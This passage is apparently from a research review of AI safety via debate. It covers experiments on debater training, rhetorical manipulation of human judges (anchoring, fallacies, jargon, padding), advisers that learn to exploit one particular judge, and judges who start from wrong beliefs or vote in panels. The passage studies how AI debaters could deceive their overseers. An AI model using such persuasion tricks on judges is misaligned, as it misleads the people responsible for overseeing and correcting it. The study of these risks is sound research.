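*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an attempt to improve debaters by training them. The debaters were versions of Anthropic's Claude 2, arguing about QuALITY passages that the judge could not see. Each wrote one argument without reading its opponent's. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the argument the judge preferred and penalised the other by the same amount, which depended on how strong the judge's preference was.

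The debaters' ratings rose with training, and rose further when the model also selected among several drafts. Judge accuracy was not strongly related to the ratings. Radhakrishnan thought the models' limited ability was the more likely reason, and did not consider the result serious evidence against debate.

Training the judge had a clearer effect. Radhakrishnan trained it on the correct answers to 1,586 questions while the debaters were learning, then tested it on 500 others. Its accuracy, averaged over debaters of different strengths, rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions but never shown any arguments, stayed at about 67%. Learning which kinds of answers tend to be right would have helped both judges, so the first had become better at using arguments.

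These accuracy figures, like those of Khan and colleagues, come from debates between equally skilled opponents. Radhakrishnan found that differences in skill between debaters seriously affected accuracy. Under the Elo formula, for example, if arguing for the correct answer adds 200 points to a debater's rating, accuracy is 76% when the debaters are equally skilled but 50% when the incorrect debater is 200 points more skilled. The most trained judge was less affected by such mismatches, but still vulnerable to them.

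Kenton et al. looked for the same relationship across nine tasks. In three of them, only the debaters could read the source text, as in QuALITY. In the others, which covered areas such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge and the debaters had the same information. Five debaters, built from Google's Gemma and Gemini models and GPT-3.5, each wrote only an opening argument, and Gemini Pro 1.5 judged the arguments.

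On the tasks with a hidden text, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, but the improvement was smaller and less consistent than Khan and colleagues found. On the text tasks without a hidden source, the debaters' ratings were closer together, and the judge's accuracy differed little between them. Every debater still did better when arguing for the correct answer. This advantage was often larger when nothing was hidden, but it didn't clearly grow with skill.

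Letting Gemini Pro 1.5 choose among four drafts raised its rating as a debater without significantly changing judges' accuracy. Kenton et al. call this a mildly negative sign, because selecting drafts is an easy substitute for training. Their test may have been weaker than Khan et al.'s, since the debater's own model compared the drafts, whereas Khan et al. usually had the judge's model score them. Kenton et al. also paired the correct answer with a random wrong one instead of the most tempting one, which probably gave more skilled debaters less room to help the judge.

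### Fairer comparisons with an adviser

Kenton et al. also compared open debate with open consultancy, a less harsh baseline than the usual consultancy. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it chooses. In open debate, one debater defends its own choice and the other must oppose it. On tasks with a hidden text, the stronger model's choice was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate.

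Debate's effect depended on whether the model chose correctly, which the average doesn't show. Judges were right much more often in debate than in consultancy when the model chose wrongly, but somewhat less often when it chose correctly, because the opponent talked them out of some right answers. When supervising an adviser that is usually right, judges have many more chances to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one.

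Arnesen and colleagues kept the assigned answers but built stronger baselines and trained their debaters. They started with a small version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and first trained it on transcripts of human and GPT-4-Turbo debates. The model then debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories. At each turn, one side wrote two alternative speeches, and the software continued the debate separately from each. Each speech was scored using the judge's confidence at the end, and training made the model more likely to write the kind of speech that scored higher. This was a version of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

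The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the team had trained to imitate human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before this training, it sided with the single adviser in consultancy 72% of the time. Correcting that bias made consultancy a stronger baseline for comparison with debate.

Self-play training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, a small gain but one very unlikely to be due to chance. The judge's training included no transcripts from these debaters, and the debaters' rewards did not depend on the correct answer. A separate model, trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, also became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

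The team then tested that adviser in three ways:

- In single consultancy, the adviser argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it.
- In ensembled consultancy, the adviser argues for each answer in a separate session, and the software averages the two verdicts. If the judge gives answer A 80% after hearing the case for A, and gives answer B 70% after hearing the case for B, the average for A is 55%. The judge's tendency to believe whoever is speaking largely cancels out.
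- In double consultancy, the judge reads the cases for both answers together, but neither adviser has seen the other's speeches.

The table gives average accuracy over all stages of training. The last two columns split the questions by whether the debate model, before self-play, picked the correct answer when it could choose a side. It picked correctly 66% of the time.

| Protocol | All questions | Model picked the correct answer | Model picked the wrong answer |
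|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Judges were 9 points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. About 4 of those points come from hearing a case for each answer, and about 3 more come from reading the cases side by side. Double consultancy also has both of these features, so debate's other features account for only about 2 points. Those 2 points come mostly from the harder questions, where debate beat double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones.

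Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that rebuttal influenced the judge, though it would be the obvious source of the remainder. They trained another set of models to give only one speech each, so neither side could reply. Debate and double consultancy then look identical to the judge and differ only in how the models trained. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start of training. In the second half, every version of the debate model led to higher accuracy than every version of the consultancy model, although the debate model's lead over the final consultancy model was not statistically significant.

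The training itself therefore seems to help. During training, the debaters in the main experiment nearly doubled the number of words they quoted. The lone adviser came to quote less, though this trend was barely significant, and by the end 98% of the quoted text in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The debaters' methods also carried over to another judge better than the advisers' did. The correlation between win rates with the trained judge and win rates with GPT-4o was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for advisers, which suggests that the advisers had partly learned what worked on one particular judge. An opponent probably discourages this, because an unsupported claim looks weaker beside a well-supported one.

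### Why skill might favour the correct side

Khan and colleagues see their results as support for the idea that telling the truth is easier than lying. A story usually contains more passages that support the correct answer, so a debater who gets better at searching the story should gain more when arguing for that answer. A debater arguing for a wrong answer can also improve, but it runs out of good evidence sooner.

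If this explanation is right, accuracy should rise most where debaters can show the judge hard evidence, and stronger debaters should use more of it. Both predictions have some support. Kenton et al. saw a clear rise only when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues found that within each model family, stronger debaters used more verified quotes, and that weaker debaters invented quotes more often. The model judge's higher accuracy when shown only the quotes also fits.

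A less encouraging possibility is that the correct debater wins because models trained to be honest are bad at lying. When Khan and colleagues gave the incorrect debater separate instructions that included tips on deception, judge accuracy rose, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. They recommend optimizing debaters for their rating instead of judge accuracy, since a debater that concedes lowers its own rating.

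Reluctance to lie would explain why the correct side has an advantage, but it doesn't easily explain why the advantage grows with debater skill. Selecting the most persuasive of 16 drafts should discard concessions and half-hearted arguments, and so help the incorrect side more. That happened in consultancy, but in debate the correct side's advantage grew as ratings rose. The trend across different models is less informative, because a more capable model may also have had more effective honesty training.

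The results of Arnesen and colleagues also suggest that poor lying isn't the whole explanation. They trained their model on arguments from people who had defended wrong answers, then trained it to win on either side. This should have made it much less reluctant to defend wrong answers, yet judges' accuracy still rose. It rose even on questions where the model's own choice was wrong. If the model argued well only for answers it believed, judges should have done worse than chance on those questions, but they were right 65.7% of the time. However, the model's choice is only a rough guide to what it believed, because it was trained to defend answers, not select them.

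Human debaters give some further support. They had not been trained the way developers train models, and judges at New York University were right more often with them than with GPT-4. Honesty training may still explain much of the correct side's advantage on tasks without a hidden text. Khan et al. observed that models often concede on general-knowledge questions, where it is hard to make a plausible case for the wrong answer. This fits Kenton et al.'s finding that the correct side had a large advantage on such tasks and that this advantage did not clearly grow with skill.

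Another possible explanation is that skilled debaters simply show the judge more of the story. If so, accuracy should depend on how much evidence the judge sees from both sides, and little on whether the debaters answer each other. The strong performance of double consultancy fits this prediction, as does the finding that a second round of speeches did not improve accuracy.

The two training experiments also suggest that judges are more accurate when debaters quote more. In Radhakrishnan's, the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant as the debaters improved, and accuracy showed no strong link with skill. In the one by Arnesen and colleagues, quotation nearly doubled and accuracy rose. The experiments used different models, judges and training methods, so this is only a hint. A direct test would fix the number of quoted words and vary how well the debaters choose them.

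This explanation is compatible with the idea that evidence favours the correct side, since extra quotes would not help the judge if they supported both answers equally. If better debaters help mainly by finding passages, judges' accuracy should stop rising once both sides have found the best ones, and skill may add little on questions that depend on reasoning instead of quotation.

Honesty training remains the hardest factor to rule out. Kenton et al. proposed repeating their study with models trained to be helpful but not specifically honest. None of these four studies did so, and all of them used models from 2024 or earlier. Reinforcement learning against a judge, which researchers tried again in 2026, pushes a debater harder to win than selecting among drafts does, so it better tests whether the correct side keeps its advantage.

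## Detective debates with deliberate rhetorical manipulation, 2026

A debater trained only to win may learn to sound convincing as well as to find good evidence. Earlier experiments with human judges reveal little about this. Michael and colleagues blamed rhetoric for only two of the 24 debates their judges got wrong, but they looked for causes by reading transcripts, which can miss an influence the judge never noticed. They also acknowledged that they had not tested debate against strong prior opinions or cognitive biases. A more sensitive method is to add a rhetorical technique to some copies of a debate and compare the verdicts.

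In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and three colleagues at Brown University had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement.

### Four stories and 68 debates

The stories come from Del and Fishel's *True Detective* (2022), a collection of short mysteries from a website. The site's readers name the right culprit 47% of the time on average. The Brown team chose four stories without serious crimes, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase and a school trophy. In each debate, one language model accuses the culprit and another accuses the innocent suspect whom readers found most suspicious.

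Only the debaters can read the story. Each side speaks three times, first recounting the facts, then making its accusation, then rebutting the other side's. The debaters may select and interpret facts but may not invent any. The team wrote one plain debate for each story as a baseline, then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four techniques:

- Anchoring: the debater presents one incriminating point as the centre of the case and returns to it in the rebuttal, asking whether anything outweighs it.
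- Fallacies: the debater relies on one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as offering a false choice between two explanations or attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim.
- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic language. In the team's own example, a witness's mistake about the time becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency".
- Length: the debater adds a second reason, with its own facts and explanation, to both speeches.

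The team made two versions of each technique for each side of each story, for a total of 64 manipulated debates, and also used four plain ones. The judges, recruited online, earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work and another 50 cents for naming the culprit. They could not question the debaters.

### Why both sides used the techniques

Suppose judges pick the culprit in 70% of plain debates, but jargon confuses them so much that they guess. If only the incorrect debater used jargon, that debater's share of the votes would rise from 30% to 50%, and the confusion would look like persuasion. If the correct debater used jargon in other copies of the same debates, that debater's share would fall from 70% to 50%, and the two changes would cancel out. A technique that wins votes raises accuracy when the correct debater uses it and lowers accuracy when the incorrect debater does.

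The techniques appear to have persuaded judges whether the accusation was true or false. Going by the published counts, judges were right about 60% of the time when the correct debater used a technique and about 43% when the incorrect debater did, compared with 51% in plain debates. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was almost the same in manipulated and plain debates.

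### The size of the shift

Judges chose the manipulated side in 58.6% of manipulated debates. If the techniques had no effect, judges would have chosen it about half the time, because each technique appeared about equally often on both sides. The team estimated the shift towards the manipulated side at 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

| Technique | Judges | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
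|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 297 | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own, and the team found no evidence that their effects differed (p = .956). The experiment is therefore evidence that rhetoric of these kinds influences people, but it is not evidence that jargon in particular does or that length matters most.

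Another problem with the estimate for length is that the longer speeches contained more evidence. In the necklace story, a guest called Fiona stole the necklace, and her pointed heels left dents in the bedroom carpet. The incorrect debater accuses Colonel Barrow, whose suit has large pockets. In one debate where the colonel's accuser spoke longer, a judge chose the colonel because the pockets seemed stronger evidence of opportunity than the dents. The model that prepared the arguments had listed the pockets as an additional reason to suspect him. This extra evidence, rather than the length of the speeches, may have won the vote.

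The pooled estimate is more reliable, but its interval is probably too narrow to apply to other stories, because the analysis treats the 369 verdicts as independent although they come from 68 debates about four stories. The team registered its main hypothesis before collecting data, but the plan did not specify the reading-speed limit that removed 29 of the 31 excluded participants.

The average also hides a difference between the two speakers. In plain debates, 71% of judges chose the side that spoke first. That share was 67% when the first speaker used a technique and 50% when the second speaker did. The techniques therefore gained the second speaker 21 points and the first speaker nothing. The team's statistical model assumes that a technique is equally effective for either speaker, and it predicts a share of 61% in plain debates, 10 points below the observed figure. Only 72 people judged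 plain debates, so the mismatch may be chance. Another possible explanation is that a side already well ahead has little to gain from rhetoric.

### Whether judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias, which the questionnaire defined as features of style, presentation or reasoning that might influence a judge. About 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, as did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 88 of the 297 judges of manipulated debates (30%) identified the manipulated side, and 33 (11%) also identified the technique. Judges recognised length most often, with 21% of those who saw it naming both the side and the technique, compared with about 8% for each of the other techniques.

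Judges who identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges (p = .014). They may have discounted the argument because they recognised a technique. But judges answered the questions after giving their verdict, and a judge who has just rejected one side may be more likely to call that side biased. Warning a random half of the judges before they read the debate would show whether awareness protects them.

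Identifying the manipulated side did not make judges more accurate. Judges who identified it were right 52% of the time, and those who did not were right 51% of the time. The manipulated side was telling the truth in about half of the debates, so a judge who distrusts it will reject true accusations as well as false ones. Noticing rhetoric helps a judge find the truth only if liars use more of it than honest debaters.

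Judges who said they knew the technique used in their debate were just as likely to choose the manipulated side as those who did not. Judges whose written explanations relied on physical evidence, such as the dents in the carpet, still chose the manipulated side 69% of the time.

Judges' confidence did not predict their accuracy. The 107 judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Confident verdicts were far more reliable in the 2024 test by Khan and colleagues, whose judges had more practice and could use verified quotes. In the detective debates, more confident judges were slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side, so keeping only the confident verdicts would not have removed the effect of the rhetoric.

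### Whether speaking first helped

Judges were right 63% of the time when the correct debater spoke first and 41% when the correct debater spoke second (p < .001). The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. Model judges in earlier experiments had mostly favoured whoever spoke last.

This format could plausibly favor the first speaker. Neither accusation answers the other, and each side then gets one rebuttal, so the second speaker lacks the extra reply that usually comes with going second. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, had earlier described anchoring as giving too much weight to the first information received, and proposed studying it through the position of speeches. By that definition, speaking order tests anchoring more directly than the anchoring technique does, because the judge has already heard another accusation when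 the second speaker uses the technique.

However, the experiment cannot show that speaking order caused the gap, because the team never reversed the speakers within a story. According to the appendix, the correct debater always speaks first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the briefcase and trophy stories, so the gap could come from differences between the stories. The team nevertheless claims in the appendix that the balanced design allows them to estimate the effect of position without confounding. The design does separate order from the techniques, since both speakers used them in every story, but not from the stories.

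The stories themselves differed considerably. The team reports accuracy for each one, apparently among the 242 judges whose written explanations it analysed.

| Story | Correct debater spoke | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 72% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 66% |
| School trophy | Second | 51% |
| Briefcase | Second | 29% |

Accuracy differs by 22 points between the trophy and briefcase stories, although the debaters spoke in the same order in both. That difference is as large as the supposed effect of speaking order. If order made no difference and the team had assigned it to stories at random, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the correct debater spoke first in the two highest-scoring stories. The reported p-value is far smaller because the team calculated it from the number of judges rather than the number of stories.

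The team also found that judges chose the manipulated side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. This difference follows from judges choosing the first speaker more often overall, so it is not separate evidence for an order effect. The overall preference for the first speaker could itself result from two easy stories and two hard ones.

Still, other figures in the appendix are some evidence against story difficulty as the explanation. Website readers who had the full text preferred the culprit to the same innocent suspect by about five to one in the quarterback story and six to one in the trophy story. The preference was much weaker in the necklace story (1,040 votes to 913) and the briefcase story (830 to 594). Each speaking order therefore had one story that readers found easy and one they found hard. Six language models also judged the plain debates, and they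 were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the correct debater spoke first and in 8 of 12 when that debater spoke second.

Neither comparison measures how hard the debates were for people. A debate can omit the clue that makes the full story easy to solve, and the models may have their own order biases. The first-speaker advantage is a reasonable hypothesis, which the team could test by running the same debates with the speakers reversed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided confounding by speaking order by having debaters write simultaneously and presenting their arguments in both orders.

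### How far the experiment tests debate

Debate relies on the opponent to point out bad arguments, but these opponents had no chance to do so because the team left their speeches unchanged from the plain debate. The opponent never objected when a debater attacked an exaggerated version of their claim, and nobody put a debater's jargon into ordinary words for the judge.

Keeping those speeches fixed ensures that any change in the verdicts comes from the manipulated side. But it also prevents the opponent from exposing the manipulation, which is the protection debate is meant to provide. The experiment shows that rhetoric can sway people even when they also hear a case for the other answer. It does not test whether they would resist a technique after an opponent had exposed it, so the title's claim that debate is "compromised" goes further than the evidence.

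The team also ran no consultancies, so the results cannot show whether debate makes people easier or harder to manipulate. A single adviser using the same techniques might have moved judges by much more than 8.6 points, or by less.

The 8.6-point shift depends partly on how the team selected its debates. It showed each manipulated debate to the six models and generated a new version unless at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Ordinary jargon or anchoring would probably have a smaller effect on people. But 8.6 points is not an upper limit, because training would apply similar selection. A debater rewarded for winning keeps whatever works, and it could make many more attempts against the judge it has to persuade. The debaters also used the techniques because the team told them to, so the experiment did not measure how often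 a trained debater would discover them.

The judges' low accuracy makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. They were right in 51.5% of all the debates, barely better than chance, and style can influence a verdict more when the arguments leave the judge unsure. In the team's statistical model, the same effect on the odds would shift verdicts by about 4 percentage points for a judge who is right 88% of the time, as human judges were in the 2024 debates. That estimate assumes a technique's effect on the odds doesn't depend on the strength of the evidence, which nobody has tested.

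Even without manipulation, these debates gave judges no measurable help. The judges spent little time and could not ask for missing facts, and the website's mysteries are hard even for people who can read them in full. The debaters also followed a fixed plan for what to argue in each speech, so the correct debater could not adapt to exploit a weakness in the opponent's case. Any of these factors may explain why the judges did so much worse than those in the 2023 and 2024 experiments, but the study did not vary them.

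Only one side used a technique in each manipulated debate. In self-play training, both debaters would tend to learn the same techniques. The effects might then cancel out, or the rhetoric might leave less room for evidence and make the verdict closer to a guess. Testing this would require comparing judges' accuracy when both sides use the techniques with their accuracy in plain debates, on stories where judges can already do better than chance.

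## Judges who begin with a wrong belief, alone and in panels

Most judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion about the answer, but people who supervise real AI systems often will. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias in 2018. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 asked judges for their answer before showing them any arguments, so the researchers could see which judges changed their minds and in which direction.

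### Mainstream and sceptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues chose 68 judges from 650 people they screened. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. For each claim, they said whether it was true and how confident they were, questioned two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and then answered again. The models could cite sources.

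| Judges | Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, whereas consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. Debate therefore beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptical judges, though the 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant. The difference in debate's advantage between the two groups could also be due to chance (p = .13).

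The sceptical judges were only slightly less accurate to begin with, so this doesn't really compare people with right and wrong beliefs. People often can't judge a specific claim from their general outlook. For example, someone who thinks masks work may not know whether a homemade cloth mask blocks aerosols less well than a surgical one.

The judges' confidence in their first answer better predicts whether they are corrected. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those who were at least 70% confident. The single adviser also corrected less than half of the most confident group (42%), and the difference from debate was well within chance.

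Judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues switched more often than not when an adviser disagreed with them, contrary to the paper's suggestion that judges often resist such an adviser. The adviser argued against the judge's first answer in 223 sessions, and the judge switched to the adviser's answer in about 133 of them (60%). Judges switched 75% of the time when the adviser was right and 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong.

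Mainstream judges were more likely than sceptical judges to abandon a right answer when the adviser argued against it (46 of 76 sessions, compared with 25 of 64). People who distrust official accounts of the pandemic may also distrust a lone AI adviser, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

### An adviser who is usually right

Judges may also have beliefs about the adviser. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues told people that a language model was usually but not always correct. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right for three of the four. Participants gave a first answer, talked with the model for as long as they liked and answered again. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

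Someone who accepted the model's answer every time would have scored 75%. Participants who had not read the two arguments scored 69%, significantly worse, and those who had read them scored 73%. The arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy, but they made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong (p < .001), in an analysis the team had not planned in advance. Kenton et al. had found a similar benefit with model judges, but those judges also became less accurate when the adviser was correct. Recchia and colleagues did not find this drop in accuracy.

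Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree. In another 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. A model that lied consistently would give them fewer contradictions to find.

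For a person who knows nothing about contract law, trusting an adviser who is right three times in four is the best available policy, so such trust is not in itself a bias. It becomes a mistake only when the person could have noticed that a particular answer was wrong. Overall accuracy can't distinguish this mistake from reasonable trust.

A second study gave people more time and let them check answers online. The team hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of research per question. They first read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up. The two groups scored 73% and 74%, about the same as the model alone. Research also made people more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for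 what one already believes. Nobody argued for the other answer, so we can't tell from this study whether an opponent would have helped.

### Ten unfamiliar topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closest of the three to testing debate on people who are wrong. Carro and colleagues picked ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged the sample so that about half the judges held a false general belief about their topic.

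In a topic on supersonic flight, a judge first said whether humans had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound, then answered a narrower question about American policy in the 1970s. The correct answer was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false answer was that it had funded exploratory research and then lost interest. A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will find the false answer more plausible.

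Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the narrower question in three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. The correct debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The debate had no hidden text or verified quotes, so the judge had to decide which debater's facts to believe.

The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, each of whom judged one session. Among the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

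### Judges corrected and judges misled

Accuracy can stay almost the same even when an adviser persuades many judges to change their answers. In the consultancies run by Carro and colleagues, 34 of the 80 judges changed their answer. Sixteen moved from the wrong answer to the right one and 18 moved the other way, so the number of correct judges fell by only two.

The table separates the two movements in both experiments. The counts follow from the published percentages.

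| Experiment | Protocol | Began wrong | Corrected | Began right | Misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 165 | 74 (45%) | 283 | 43 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 173 | 79 (46%) | 275 | 85 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 54 | 19 (35%) | 38 | 4 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 39 | 16 (41%) | 41 | 18 (44%) |

In both experiments, a single adviser corrected at least as large a share of the mistaken judges as a debate did. Debate came out ahead because it misled far fewer of the judges who were already right. People do correct their judgements through debate, as the title of the 2026 paper says, but they also do so when they hear from one adviser who happens to be right. Debate adds an opponent who, as in the story experiments, can supply the facts that an adviser arguing for the wrong answer leaves out.

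The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% needs some caution because it amounts to 15 people, and a final accuracy of 53 out of 92 is compatible with a true rate from about 47% to 68%. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Judges who knew nothing and guessed again would drift towards 50% without any help from the debate. But if the judges had been guessing again, about half of the 38 who started right would have switched to the wrong answer, and only four did.

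Most of the gain came from judges with a false general belief. Nine of these 45 judges (20%) were right before the debate and 20 (44%) were right afterwards, so most were still wrong. Among judges with a true general belief, the share who were right rose from 62% to 70%.

To test whether the correction spread beyond the question debated, Carro and colleagues had 89 other people read a debate on one question and then answer a different question about the same topic. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The figure for ordinary debates was 57.6%, and the team takes this similarity as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the true difference could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other, so the transfer could also be much weaker.

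Judges' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 10 points in debate and by 16 points in consultancy, even though accuracy did not improve there. After a debate, more confident judges were still more likely to be right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same pool. In the COVID-19 debates, judges who were more than 80% confident tended to be overconfident, though less so than after consultancy.

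### Model judges that know the answer, and models told to be wrong

Language models are harder to test this way because the facts are usually in their training data. When Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to five commercial models, all five were right at least 84% of the time before reading any arguments.

| Model judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts misled |
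|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 | 17 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant (p = .044). The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 narrowly missed significance (p = .068). Claude also lost accuracy in consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so it may be easily persuaded to abandon correct answers, with or without a second debater. Three small open models lost accuracy as well. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72% to 48%, and was only 27% when the incorrect debater's argument came first.

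The team wrote a true or a false general belief into each model judge's instructions. Debate often pushed these judges further towards that belief. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when the belief was true and fell from 17% to 6% when it was false. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so its overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point, even though 60 of its 396 verdicts changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 4% to 20% with a false belief.

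These results may reflect instruction-following more than prejudice. The model was told to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate contained strong reasons to do so. A model that sticks to the false answer could be doing a good job of playing the assigned role.

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge debates using personas based on the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. With a persona, it was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Without one, it was right in 69.8%, about the same as people. The team presents judging with personas as a promising way to supervise other models.

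However, the personas did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time by chance. The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but the experiment doesn't show why, and GPT-4o with a persona would be a poor way to predict what a sceptical person would decide.

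### Why voting removes some errors and keeps others

An obvious remedy for a judge who may start with a wrong belief is to ask several judges. Theorists have also proposed juries to protect against debaters who learn to exploit a particular judge. A jury helps less when its members make the same mistakes.

Suppose each judge on a panel of three is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

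Now suppose that the same 30% of questions mislead every judge. Each judge is still right 70% of the time, and so is the panel, whatever its size. In an intermediate case, 20% of questions mislead every judge, and each judge is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, which again makes 70% overall.

| How the mistakes overlap | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 78% | 87% |
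| One question in five misleads everybody | 70% | 77% | 80% |
| The same questions mislead everybody | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the middle row, the panel's accuracy cannot exceed 80%, however many judges it has. Voting also lowers accuracy when judges are usually wrong. If three independent judges are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

Some panels weight votes by confidence. If two judges choose answer A with confidence ratings of 30 and 40, and a third chooses B with a rating of 90, A wins a simple majority vote but B wins the weighted vote, 90 to 70. Weighting helps only if confident judges are right more often.

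### Panels of people

Khan and colleagues combined judges' verdicts on debates by confidence-weighted voting and reached 95–98% accuracy, getting only one or two of the 47 test questions wrong. About five people judged each question in each format. If five judges who were each right 88% of the time made independent mistakes, a simple majority would be right nearly 99% of the time. The combined verdicts came close to that, so the judges' mistakes seem to have overlapped little.

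Each judge had read a different transcript, which helped. A supervisor who shows one transcript to five people should expect a smaller gain, because all five will lack the same passage.

Carro and colleagues sorted 216 judges from their other experiments into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted before and after the debate. The judges in each group had read the same debate, and many had started with a false belief. Simple majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Votes weighted by confidence were right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% after. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

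The rise to 65.3% shows how reading a debate changed the accuracy of groups, not how a panel compares with a single judge. After reading a debate, 43 of the 216 individuals switched to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, a net gain of 13 points, while the groups gained 19. Voting exaggerates the change because it lowers accuracy when most judges are wrong, as they were before the debate, and raises it when most are right.

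The benefit of the panel itself was smaller. Individual judges in the experiments that supplied the groups were right about 59% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time by majority vote, close to the observed 62.5%. Weighting votes by confidence changed the outcome in a net two of the 72 groups, too few to show that it is better than a simple majority vote.

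Weighted voting was still less accurate when most members of a group had started from a false general belief. It was right in 44% of those groups, compared with 86% of the groups where most members had started from a true one.

Discussing the debate did not help the judges. In one version of the experiment, small groups of judges discussed it in a chat room for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it, while their average confidence rose by 5 points. Among people who discussed the debate with two language models, accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

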